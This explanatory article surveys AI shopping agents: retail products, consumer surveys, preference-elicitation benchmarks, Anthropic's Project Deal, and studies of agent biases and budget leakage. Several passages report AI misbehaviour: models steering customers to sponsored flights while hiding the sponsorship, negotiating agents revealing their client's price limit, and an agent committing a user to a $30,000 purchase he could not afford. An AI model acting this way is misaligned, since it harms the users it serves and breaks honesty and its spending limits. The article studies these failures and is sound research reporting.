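# Delegating purchases to a personal AI agent: what users must disclose and how preference learning goes wrong

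## What a purchasing agent does and how far people let it go

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for products, compares them and can buy them on a user's behalf. Amazon released its shopping assistant in February 2024. OpenAI began letting people buy inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and by November 2026 Visa, Mastercard and American Express were working with OpenAI on ways for agents to pay.

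To shop for a user, an agent needs to know things such as their budget, the brands they trust, what they can't eat or wear, and what went wrong last time. Users tell the agent some of this, and it infers the rest from their past purchases. The profile is everything the agent has been told or has inferred about what the user wants. An agent can make a bad purchase from this profile without malfunctioning, because an order can match the purchase record perfectly and still be something the user doesn't want. The harm depends partly on what the user lets the agent do without asking.

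### One order, from request to return

Ruth, an invented shopper, drinks the same coffee every morning and wants it restocked before it runs out. Her running shoes have worn through and she wants a new pair. Every Friday she buys crisps, although she says she wants to eat fewer.

The shoe purchase starts with a request for "new running shoes, about what the last ones cost". The request doesn't give her size, the old brand or the old price, so the agent looks them up in her profile. On Amazon, the profile draws on much more than orders. When Amazon renamed its Rufus assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, it said the new version would use purchases, browsing and conversations, including those with an Echo speaker at home. Customers can ask what the assistant has stored about their family, pets, interests or diet, and change it.

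Ruth's agent then searches for shoes, but it can search only the shops that admit it, so it may miss the pair she would have liked best. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* found that retailers' policies differ widely. QVC lets an agent complete an order, including payment. The fashion group Tapestry accepts sales that come through Google's AI tools but bars agents from the checkout on its own site. Amazon, which is developing its own agents, blocks everyone else's. It has since blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. Amazon also won a court order in March against Comet, the agent of the AI company Perplexity, but an appeals court overturned it in August, and the case continues.

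The agent compares the price, features and reviews of the shoes it finds, then picks one pair or a short list. The next step is checkout, which Amazon described in 2025 for Buy for Me, a service in which its software buys from other companies' websites. The customer taps a button on the product page and confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method. The agent then enters the customer's encrypted details in the brand's own checkout. The brand delivers the goods and handles returns. If the shoes are too narrow, Ruth returns them to the brand, and the reason she gives may never reach the profile the agent used to pick them.

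### Recommending, buying after confirmation, buying alone

An agent can stop at different points in this sequence. It can recommend a product and leave Ruth to pay. It can buy after confirmation, preparing each order for Ruth to approve. Or it can buy alone, using a permission she gave earlier. The auto-purchase line separates what she lets it buy alone from what it must first confirm with her.

Alexa for Shopping compares products and will also buy an item when its price falls to a level the customer has set. Amazon says it charges the customer's default payment method. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the shopper types something like "buy these headphones when they're 30% off" and ticks a box marked "Auto Buy". The purchase then goes through without further approval, though the shopper has a day to cancel.

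Amazon is more careful with open-ended errands. Customers can use its Scheduled Actions to look for healthy children's snacks every month or restock paper towels, but the feature only notifies them or fills the cart, which they review before checking out. Amazon also waits for approval when customers reorder by text message, an option it opened to a small group of invited US customers in November, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays*.

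In these features, the software pays unprompted only after the customer has picked the product and the price, so it decides only when to buy. If the software picks the product, the customer makes the payment. This matters for preference learning because buying specified headphones at a specified price requires almost no guessing about what the person likes. Neither arrangement suits Ruth's coffee very well. A price trigger would buy it when it is cheap, which may not be when she is running out, and a Scheduled Action would leave it in the cart until she remembered to look.

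Other large retailers still have shoppers confirm or complete their purchases themselves. Target sells through Google Search and Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and its own app inside ChatGPT, and it says shoppers confirm their purchases in all of them, according to ConsumerAffairs. Walmart has put its assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Customers sign in with their Walmart account, synchronise their carts and complete the purchase in Walmart's own system (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*).

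Walmart arrived at this design after trying another. Under Instant Checkout, as OpenAI described it in September 2025, a user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. Walmart put about 200,000 products on it that November, but shoppers who used it bought at only about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site. Etsy saw no large volume of sales either. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, citing Wired, reports Walmart executive Daniel Danker's explanation that people feared getting five boxes instead of one and already had other things in their Walmart cart. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reported that OpenAI demoted the feature in March 2026, conceding that it lacked flexibility, and shifted its effort to product discovery.

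Instant Checkout never bought anything without a confirmation, so this episode doesn't prove that shoppers distrust agents with money. If Danker is right, it lost out because a shopping cart worked better.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). It is available at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through the company's personal agent service, dots. Before approving a purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. These details let Ruth catch a wrong price or a duplicate order, but they don't show whether the agent passed over a shoe she would have preferred. OpenAI also plans to let users authorise purchases in advance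 by spending limit, product category or time period, but the first release leaves those controls out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*.

PayBox, a wallet that the payments company MoonPay launched in July 2026, gives a Claude or ChatGPT agent money to spend. The user can tell the agent in plain English to buy something from any merchant equipped to deal with agents. Fortune (2026) reports that users can limit it to purchases under $100, or have it notify them before each one. A user who sets only the price cap lets the agent both choose the product and pay for it. Visa and OpenAI described similar controls in June: spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). A Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the company expects people to approve most agent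 purchases individually at first.

### What the shopper wants and what the agent has to go on

"What Ruth wants" is too loose a phrase because it can refer to three kinds of preference. A stated preference is one the user has put into words for the agent, such as Ruth's wish to eat fewer crisps. An inferred preference is one the agent attributes to the user from purchases, returns, reviews or conversations. Ruth buys a packet every Friday, which clearly suggests that she likes crisps. An endorsed preference is one the user would stand by after reflection, knowing the relevant facts.

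Neither Ruth's words nor her receipts establish whether she would endorse buying fewer crisps. Her purchases may be lapses, or she may have said "fewer crisps" in January because it seemed the right thing to say. If she thought it over, she might decide that one packet on a Friday is a pleasure worth keeping. The coffee is a clear case because she asks for it, buys it and would stand by it. The shoes are less clear. Her purchase history suggests the same model again, but whether she would endorse that depends on things her receipts don't record, such as how her knees felt after a long run.

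In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) hands a decision to another (the agent) who has different information, different aims, or both. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) apply this idea to shopping software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They argue that such an agent never observes the user's true preferences and works instead from proxies: prompts, earlier context, past behaviour and any available demographic details. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but examples of the information gap are easy to find. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could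 not afford. The head of the company that makes the agent attributed such problems to conflicting instructions in the prompt.

The gap in aims comes more from the companies than from the software. Ruth wants good shoes at a fair price. Amazon wants that too, up to a point, but it also sells advertising. Techlicious notes that Alexa for Shopping includes sponsored products in its recommendations, though Amazon says it does so only where they are relevant. OpenAI charged merchants a fee on Instant Checkout sales and said the fee didn't influence results. Users can do little to check either claim. A human personal shopper on commission presents the same problem, but Ruth could at least question that shopper about it.

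### What people say they would allow

Published figures on how many people would let an agent spend their money vary widely. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication with its own research arm, puts the share at 6%, while Croud, a marketing agency, puts it at 69%. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three quarters of consumers are uncomfortable with the idea.

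| Survey | Respondents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Consumers | Would let an agent make a purchase on its own | 6% |
| Croud | Over 2,000 US consumers, nationally representative | Would let AI buy something without approving that transaction | 69% |
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | Uncomfortable with an agent buying and paying autonomously, even with limits and rules set in advance | About 75% |

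The Croud and Forrester results can both be true. If the two firms had polled the same people, at least 44% of them (69 plus 75, minus 100) would have been willing to allow some unapproved purchase but uncomfortable with autonomous payment. Someone might let an agent reorder coffee and still dislike the thought of it paying for things. One acceptable purchase was enough for a yes to Croud's question, and its respondents were most at ease with groceries and household essentials. Forrester asked about comfort, which is a stricter test than willingness, and the few who were comfortable mostly had in mind purchases that were routine, low-cost or under strict preset rules.

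The PYMNTS and Croud figures are much harder to reconcile because they appear to describe almost the same act. People may have understood the PYMNTS question to be about general permission to buy, and the Croud question to be about household items such as dishwasher tablets. PYMNTS also reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare, and people who think of delegation as a series of levels may take the highest level to mean something drastic. It is unclear how much of the 63-point gap this explains.

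The sponsors' interests explain some of the rest, mainly on Croud's side. Croud sells media, data and creative services to brands, which have more reason to hire it if the public is ready to buy through AI. ConsumerAffairs, which reported the survey, cautions readers about this interest and adds that the press release gave neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error. Forrester sells advice to companies, and its article ends by inviting clients to book a session. A gap between what vendors promise and what shoppers accept is good for its business, but eager shoppers would be too. PYMNTS writes for the payments industry, which has no obvious reason to want a figure as low as 6%.

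Usage data do not yet settle the argument. Amazon says the number of people using its agentic features has grown eightfold since the start of 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon adds more than 100 shopping features to Alexa*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The claim comes without a starting number and does not separate people who let the assistant pay from people who let it fill a cart. Forrester points to Apple Pay, which took more than a decade before one in four US online adults had used it in the previous three months, and Apple Pay only changed how people paid for things they had chosen themselves. The low figures are probably the better guide to how many people would give an agent open-ended authority to choose and pay. Croud's 69% is more believable as an upper limit on how many would accept an automatic purchase of something cheap that they already buy.

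## What the agent needs to be told, and what users are able to say

Ruth's agent can look up the size, brand and price of her old running shoes. It also needs facts that only Ruth knows, such as whether she would pay more for a pair that was easier on her knees. She hasn't yet formed a few of the preferences it needs. For example, she has no opinion about heel drop (the difference in height between a shoe's heel and its forefoot) because she has never heard of it.

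### The profile, item by item

In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded office workers' belongings. Each agent worked from an interview about what its owner wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. An agent choosing running shoes needs more information than that.

Ruth's budget consists of three separate facts. Say that she paid $110 for her last pair, would not go above $140 for the next, and wants the agent to spend no more than $200 a month on everything. If the agent has only the $110, it can't tell whether a $125 pair is acceptable, and it may pass over the shoe that would have suited her best. If it has only the $140 limit, it may treat the limit as the amount she wants to spend and come back with a pair at $139. The monthly total catches something that neither price reveals. Shoes at $135 and three coffee orders at $25 are each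 reasonable, but together they come to $210. If the agent has no limit at all, nothing stops it from deciding that the best shoe is the $250 one. (Her limit is also a number that sellers would like to know.)

Ruth may require a brand, prefer it, or refuse it, and an agent that confuses these will either reject good shoes or buy ones she won't wear. Refusals are the easiest to miss, since an order history with nothing from a brand looks the same whether she dislikes it or has never come across it. The agent also needs to know her reasons, or it can't tell when to make an exception. If she likes her current brand because it makes wide shoes, a wide shoe from another brand will do, and she will want to switch if her brand narrows its fit. If she refuses a brand because of how it treats its workers, a better sole won't change her mind.

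Descriptions of past purchases help the agent most when they are specific. "I hated the last ones" could lead it to drop the brand, the model, the price range or the shop. "They were fine for half an hour and then my knees hurt" suggests looking at cushioning, though it doesn't prove that cushioning was the problem, and it doesn't rule out the brand. "The toes were tight" may mean only that the user needs another half size. If Ruth tells the agent none of this, it is likely to buy the same model again, because its only evidence is that she bought the shoes and kept them. People sometimes keep shoes they dislike, for example because they missed the returns deadline.

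A need differs from a preference because no discount makes up for an unmet need. Shoes in the wrong size are worth nothing to Ruth, and a rubber or glue she is allergic to could give her a rash. An agent that adds up a product's advantages can let good reviews outweigh an allergen, so she should state her needs as conditions and have the agent rule out any product that fails one. The surface she runs on may be one of these needs, since a trail shoe with deep studs is a poor buy for someone who runs on pavements.

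People easily forget to mention what they already own, because it seems too obvious. If Ruth got a pair from her sister last month, or bought one in a shop with cash, the agent may order a second. Similarly, without a count of the coffee bags in the cupboard, the agent will reorder too early or too late.

The agent also has to know who the purchase is for. If Ruth orders shoes for her nephew without saying they are for him, they will probably arrive in her size. If she corrects the size but still doesn't mention him, the agent may keep his size 44 trail shoes in her profile as evidence about her. The recipient can also completely change what counts as a good buy. One Project Deal volunteer told her agent to spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

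| Item | What Ruth's order history may contain | What only Ruth can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The price of her last pair | Her limit for this pair and her monthly total |
| Brands | Brands she has bought | Brands she refuses, and her reasons |
| Past experiences | Returns, perhaps a review | Where the last pair hurt, and when |
| Needs | The size she last ordered | Allergies, and changes in her feet or her running |
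| Already owns | Orders from shops the agent can see | Gifts, pairs bought elsewhere, what has worn out |
| Recipient | A delivery address, sometimes a gift message | Who will wear the shoes |

The history records events, and most of what it leaves out is limits and reasons. Ruth doesn't have to recite her old orders. In five seconds she can say, "My knees hurt after half an hour, and I won't go over $140," which tells the agent two things it can't look up.

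### Why users cannot simply list their preferences

A form with a box for every feature wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be very long and Ruth couldn't complete it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested shopping agents on a clothing catalogue in which about 37 features applied to the average garment a shopper was looking for. The paper argues that most such agents, and most tests of them, assume an expert user who can answer any question about what they want.

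Saracay and colleagues describe a less expert user by letting F be all the features of a product that someone might care about, and S the subset on which this user has formed a preference so far. For an expert, S equals F from the start, so the agent only has to ask. For everyone else, S starts small and gains a feature only when the agent does something that helps that particular user form a preference about it.

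What the agent has to do depends on the feature. The paper borrows a distinction from the 1970s work of the economists Phillip Nelson, Michael Darby and Edi Karni, which sorts the features of goods by how buyers can judge them.

- **Search features** are those on which the user can answer a plain question. Ruth knows her size and her price limit.
- **Experience features** are those on which the user needs to see examples. Ruth can't say how chunky a sole she wants, but if she sees three pairs side by side she will point to one.
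- **Credence features** are those on which the user needs an explanation. Asking Ruth whether she wants a 4 mm or a 10 mm heel drop is useless until someone explains what the difference does to her stride.

In the older economics, "experience" meant using the product, and the difference matters for shoes. Ruth can tell from pictures how chunky a sole she likes, but not how a shoe feels after forty minutes. Her old shoes are her only examples of that, so a specific account of how they failed helps the agent more than her answers to another ten questions.

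The economists treated these categories as properties of the product. Saracay and colleagues suspected that the categories vary from person to person, and asked 25 study participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer the agent's question or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then got the same question again.

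No participant could answer all ten questions unaided, although 28% called themselves very familiar with sweaters. About 44% had features in all three categories, and gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

Those percentages are encouraging, but the standard for success was low. The researchers counted any written preference, so someone who looked at two necklines and typed "the round one" passed. The study did not address whether that person would still endorse the choice after wearing the sweater for a week. A few people may also have written something just to be polite, because they were asked twice.

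### How agents handle a user who isn't an expert

CoShop, the benchmark in the same paper, tests whether agents can give this kind of help. It covers clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 simulated users for each. A language model plays each user, who is modelled on a real person from the data, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five items. The simulated user then picks one, using only the preferences formed by that point. The agent and user score only if the user picks the target.

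When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the full list of preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three catalogues. With a non-expert user and five turns, it did so 27.6% of the time. Under those conditions, none of the five models tested got above 56% in any catalogue. GPT-5.2 had the best result, on clothes, and no model got above 20% on books.

Part of this loss has nothing to do with users' expertise. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer every question, so it failed to collect all the answers even from them. With non-expert users, its average fell to 27.7% because it had to teach them as well as ask questions.

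The agents taught users very little. The median number of technical explanations per conversation was zero for every model, although the prompt summarized the search, experience and credence theory. GPT-5.2 instead asked about nine questions per conversation, a fifth of them to confirm things users had already made clear. For example, it asked a simulated user who wanted a 1970s or 1980s ensemble film whether "mystery/thriller" was a hard requirement or only a strong preference. In 37% of its conversations, GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns and began searching. The smaller models used all their turns, but when the user asked for more detail about an item they had shown, they often repeated features the user had already mentioned.

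An agent can also recommend the right product without the user choosing it. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time. If Ruth has no view on width or cushioning, and her ideal shoe is third on a list of five, it looks to her much like the other four.

Saracay and colleagues then replaced the agent's description of each item it showed with a complete one from the catalogue, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. When they gave two models the user's past ratings, accuracy fell for both models in all three catalogues, as did the share of preferences that users had formed by the end. Perhaps the agents relied on the history and did less to elicit the user's preferences. The experiment doesn't establish the reason, but it counts against the hope that a long enough purchase record makes conversation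 unnecessary.

Several simplifications affect how far these results apply to real shoppers. CoShop's users form a preference after a single helpful message and never change or forget it, which makes the test too easy because real people are less cooperative. The test is also too hard in some ways. The benchmark assigns features to the three categories by comparing what the user bought with what the catalogue contains. For books, this makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 users, although real readers can say they want the new Zadie Smith novel without a technical explanation. The language model that interpreted the agents' questions identified the feature correctly only 74% of the time, so some good questions earned no credit. The benchmark also counts only one product as right for each user, while Ruth might be happy with any of six pairs.

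So 27.6% does not estimate how often a real shopper would end up content. The comparison within the benchmark is more reliable. The same model, searching the same catalogue, did very well when it had complete preferences and badly when it had to help the user find them. Ruth can make up for some of this by asking for help that agents rarely offer, such as three pairs that differ in cushioning and an explanation of what she would notice on a run.

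### A week of trading after a ten-minute interview

Anthropic asked whether agents could make deals that people were happy with, a looser question than CoShop's. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let agents built on Claude, its AI model, trade their belongings for a week, with $100 each to spend. The agents' instructions came from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much detail. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system, without asking their owners for approval. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend that arrangement outside an experiment.

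The agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000, out of more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. They rated the fairness of the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

One man arrived at the exchange to find that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic describes this partly as a sign that Claude had modelled his taste accurately. A profile also needs a list of possessions, because an agent that knows someone's taste but not what they own will tend to choose things they have already bought.

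Short interviews probably worked as well as they did because little was at stake. The participants had volunteered, the money came from their employer, and the median price was $12. They also had no single item in mind, and someone who hopes for "a few books" is easier to please than Ruth, who needs shoes that fit.

Anthropic was running a second experiment that the participants didn't know about. It ran the marketplace four times in parallel and used only one run for the real exchange of goods. In two runs, everybody's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, which is a lot when the average price is $20. The same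 seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. Anthropic asked them to rank their results from all four runs before revealing which run was real or how the runs differed. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. Fairness ratings for individual deals were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

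With only 28 people, the study can't rule out that users notice a little, and it is hard to compare a run that got you a lamp with one that got you a ruby. But the participants could see the alternatives, and Ruth never will. If her agent pays $12 more than a better one would have, the receipt won't show it.

Some people told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to bargain hard and start low. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or to what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Here, naming a price mattered more than giving advice about tone, though one small office market can't show how instructions work in general.

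### What decides when the profile is empty

If Ruth hasn't mentioned something and her history doesn't cover it, the agent still has to choose a shoe. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and told each AI model to pick one for a shopper who had given no requirements, judging "what would work well for a typical person". They tested goods such as toothpaste, staplers and fitness watches, with 500 random variations of the page for each. Each variation shuffled the positions, slightly altered the prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining" to some products.

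Because each product's position was random, the researchers could separate the effect of position from the product's merits. They gave every product a score, U, which is the sum of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. The probability that the model picks a product is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. Fitting this formula to the model's choices shows how much each factor affects them.

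Position strongly affected which product a model chose. The table shows the selection rates implied by the coefficients in the October 2025 version of the paper for eight products that differ only in position. A model with no position preference would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
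| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

GPT-4.1 is three times as likely to choose a shoe in the top left corner as an identical shoe beside it, while Claude Sonnet 4 would more often choose the one beside it. Telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Replacing the page with a plain list of product data didn't either, so the cause isn't how the models process a screen.

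The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness watch trials, compared with about 25% for each of the other models. The models never chose some stapler brands. If two people with empty profiles ask different assistants for a watch, they may get different watches for reasons unrelated to either of them.

Allouah and colleagues also found that a "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose a product, while an endorsement such as "Overall Pick" made them more likely to. For a shopper, avoiding sponsored products seems like healthy suspicion, but favoring endorsed ones seems credulous, since the platform awards the endorsements. When the researchers had another AI system rewrite a product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. *A Framework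 for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that agents' choices shifted substantially when it varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop.

An agent without instructions can miss a product that is clearly the better deal. When one of several otherwise identical products was very slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. The errors became rarer as the differences grew. The newest models had error rates close to zero when the prompt named a brand, a colour or a budget, so users have good reason to state these preferences.

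The shop was simpler than a real one, with no product pages to open and no customer profile. The models are no longer current, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These models also differed in how position affected them, and they were still less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose those the platform promoted. A new model seems to bring new leanings, so an update could change what Ruth receives even if nothing about her has changed.

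### When the agent's owner has a favourite

The agents in the mock shop had no stake in the sponsorship, but that changes if the company running the agent earns a commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. A simulated customer then asked the model to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

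Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference.

Customers whose messages implied a well-paid job got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time on average, and those who seemed less well off 48.6%. To see what was driving the choices, Wu and colleagues ran further trials in which they specified the customer's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this model:

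log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission)

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's earnings. Most models had a fairly high α and some sensitivity to the customer's wealth, while the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Dividing by wealth reflects the common idea that $200 matters less to a rich person, but a rich customer also gains nothing from the more expensive flight. An agent that reasons this way about Ruth could treat what it knows of her income as a reason to spend more of her money.

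In another experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model still brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned before answering. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in an average of 65% of the cases where they raised the alternative. For Ruth, this would be like asking for her usual brand and hearing about another one, without being told who was paying for the mention.

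These results all come from simulations that used an instruction the researchers wrote, so they don't show what Amazon or OpenAI put in their prompts. They do show that a single suggestion from the operator is enough to change the advice. The flights also differed mainly in price, which made the better choice obvious. It would be less obvious with shoes, where an agent could give a respectable reason for choosing almost any pair.

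Users may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and added a user prompt of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) asking for a table. This removed the preference for sponsored options in every model tested, except when the sponsored product harmed the user. The paper's authors think that teaching people to ask better questions won't be enough in those cases. Wu and colleagues tried a general instruction to act only in the customer's interest. It helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Asking for a table may work better because it gives the agent a definite task and puts the prices next to each other, though neither study tested that explanation.

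## What sellers can learn from what the user discloses

When Ruth tells her agent that she won't spend more than $140 on running shoes, she reveals something about her willingness to pay, which is the highest price at which she would still buy a given pair. A seller who knew her willingness to pay could use it to decide what to charge her.

### Why the limit is worth money

Suppose a running shoe costs a shop $70 and three runners are interested. Ruth would pay up to $140, the second runner up to $110 and the third up to $90. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $110, at which two people buy and it makes a profit of $80. It would make $60 at a price of $90, and $70 at $140. If it knows each runner's limit, it can charge each of them that amount and make $130. Ruth then pays $30 more, while the third runner, who would not have bought at $110, gets a pair.

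Economists call this personalised pricing, and as the third runner shows, it doesn't hurt everyone. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices would raise a firm's profit 19% above what it would earn from its best single price. More than 60% of consumers would pay less. But consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, would fall by 23%, because the minority who paid more would lose more than the rest gained.

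Competition limits how much a shop can charge. If another shop sells the same shoe for $110 and Ruth's agent can see that shop, nobody can charge her $140 for it. Customers can also take offence when they see a lower price than the one they paid. Xie cites a second experiment, by Anderson and Simester, on people who had recently paid a higher price for something the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. The risk of offence restrains a seller only if the customer sees the other price, and someone whose agent does the shopping may never see it.

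Sellers have mostly had to guess at a user's spending limit. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on personalised pricing has looked at clues such as location, browsing history and even mouse movements. An agent that talks to the shop is a new source of information, because it can reveal the limit by stating it or through the way it shops.

### Stating the limit outright

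In Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market described earlier, a participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind, saying it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket" and that a bike would turn everything around for the poor cowboy. Celine's agent could have asked for $100 but suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

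Announcing the budget doesn't seem to have cost Rowan anything, but this was an easy test. Every participant had the same budget, so the number was hardly a secret, and Anthropic says it didn't design the market to be especially competitive.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured what the same mistake costs against a harder bargainer. In this benchmark, agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for simulated people. A fixed program plays the other side, and once an agent reveals the worst terms its client would accept, the program offers exactly those terms and won't move. Liu scores each deal with this formula:

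surplus = (v − r) ÷ (v* − r)

Deals are scored by their value to the client, from 0 for a deal at the client's limit to 1 for the best result an agent could get without breaching its duties. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, without changing the agent's strategy, the average fell to 0.00.

Language models reveal their client's limit unprompted. In one episode, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would need at least $145, and it got $145. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download), which stated the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that broke it. An agent that always respects Ruth's $140 cap could therefore still lose her all the savings below it by revealing the cap.

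The fall to zero is a worst case. Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they know, which fits what happened with the bicycle. The tests also left out the largest commercial models. Still, a buyer gains little by relying on the seller's software to keep failing at this.

### Giving it away by how the agent shops

An agent can reveal how much its user would pay without ever stating the amount. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, call the cause role coherence. A language model acting for a particular kind of person asks the questions that person would ask and hesitates where they would hesitate, and a seller can infer from this behavior what the person would pay.

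In the experiment, AI agents shopped for wireless headphones for invented consumers. The most each consumer would pay was set at $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. Half the agents received a verbal description of the consumer with no dollar amount. The $50 consumer was described as a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered, the $200 one as a consultant who flew a lot, and the $500 one as a serious audiophile. The other agents received only the dollar figure and were told to keep it strictly confidential.

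Each agent then talked for up to four turns with an AI sales assistant that sold five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The assistant had instructions to answer honestly and not to push expensive products or bring up the budget. Afterwards another AI, which had no price list, read the conversation and estimated the buyer's willingness to pay. Alavi and Nozari ran 60 trials for each combination of target and instruction type, 720 in all.

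To compare the two, they fitted a straight line to the estimates. Its slope is the number of dollars the estimate rises when the target rises by one dollar. The slope was 1.00 with verbal descriptions, so a buyer willing to pay $100 more got an estimate about $100 higher. With confidential numbers, the slope was 0.21, so the estimate rose by only about $21 for the same $100 increase. The table gives the average estimates, including those from two further checks.

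| Target | Verbal description | Same conversations, identity removed | Description without money words | Confidential number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

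A slope of 1.00 means that the estimates rose one-for-one with the targets, but they could still be inaccurate. With verbal descriptions, every average estimate was too high, and only 58% of individual estimates were within 25% of the target.

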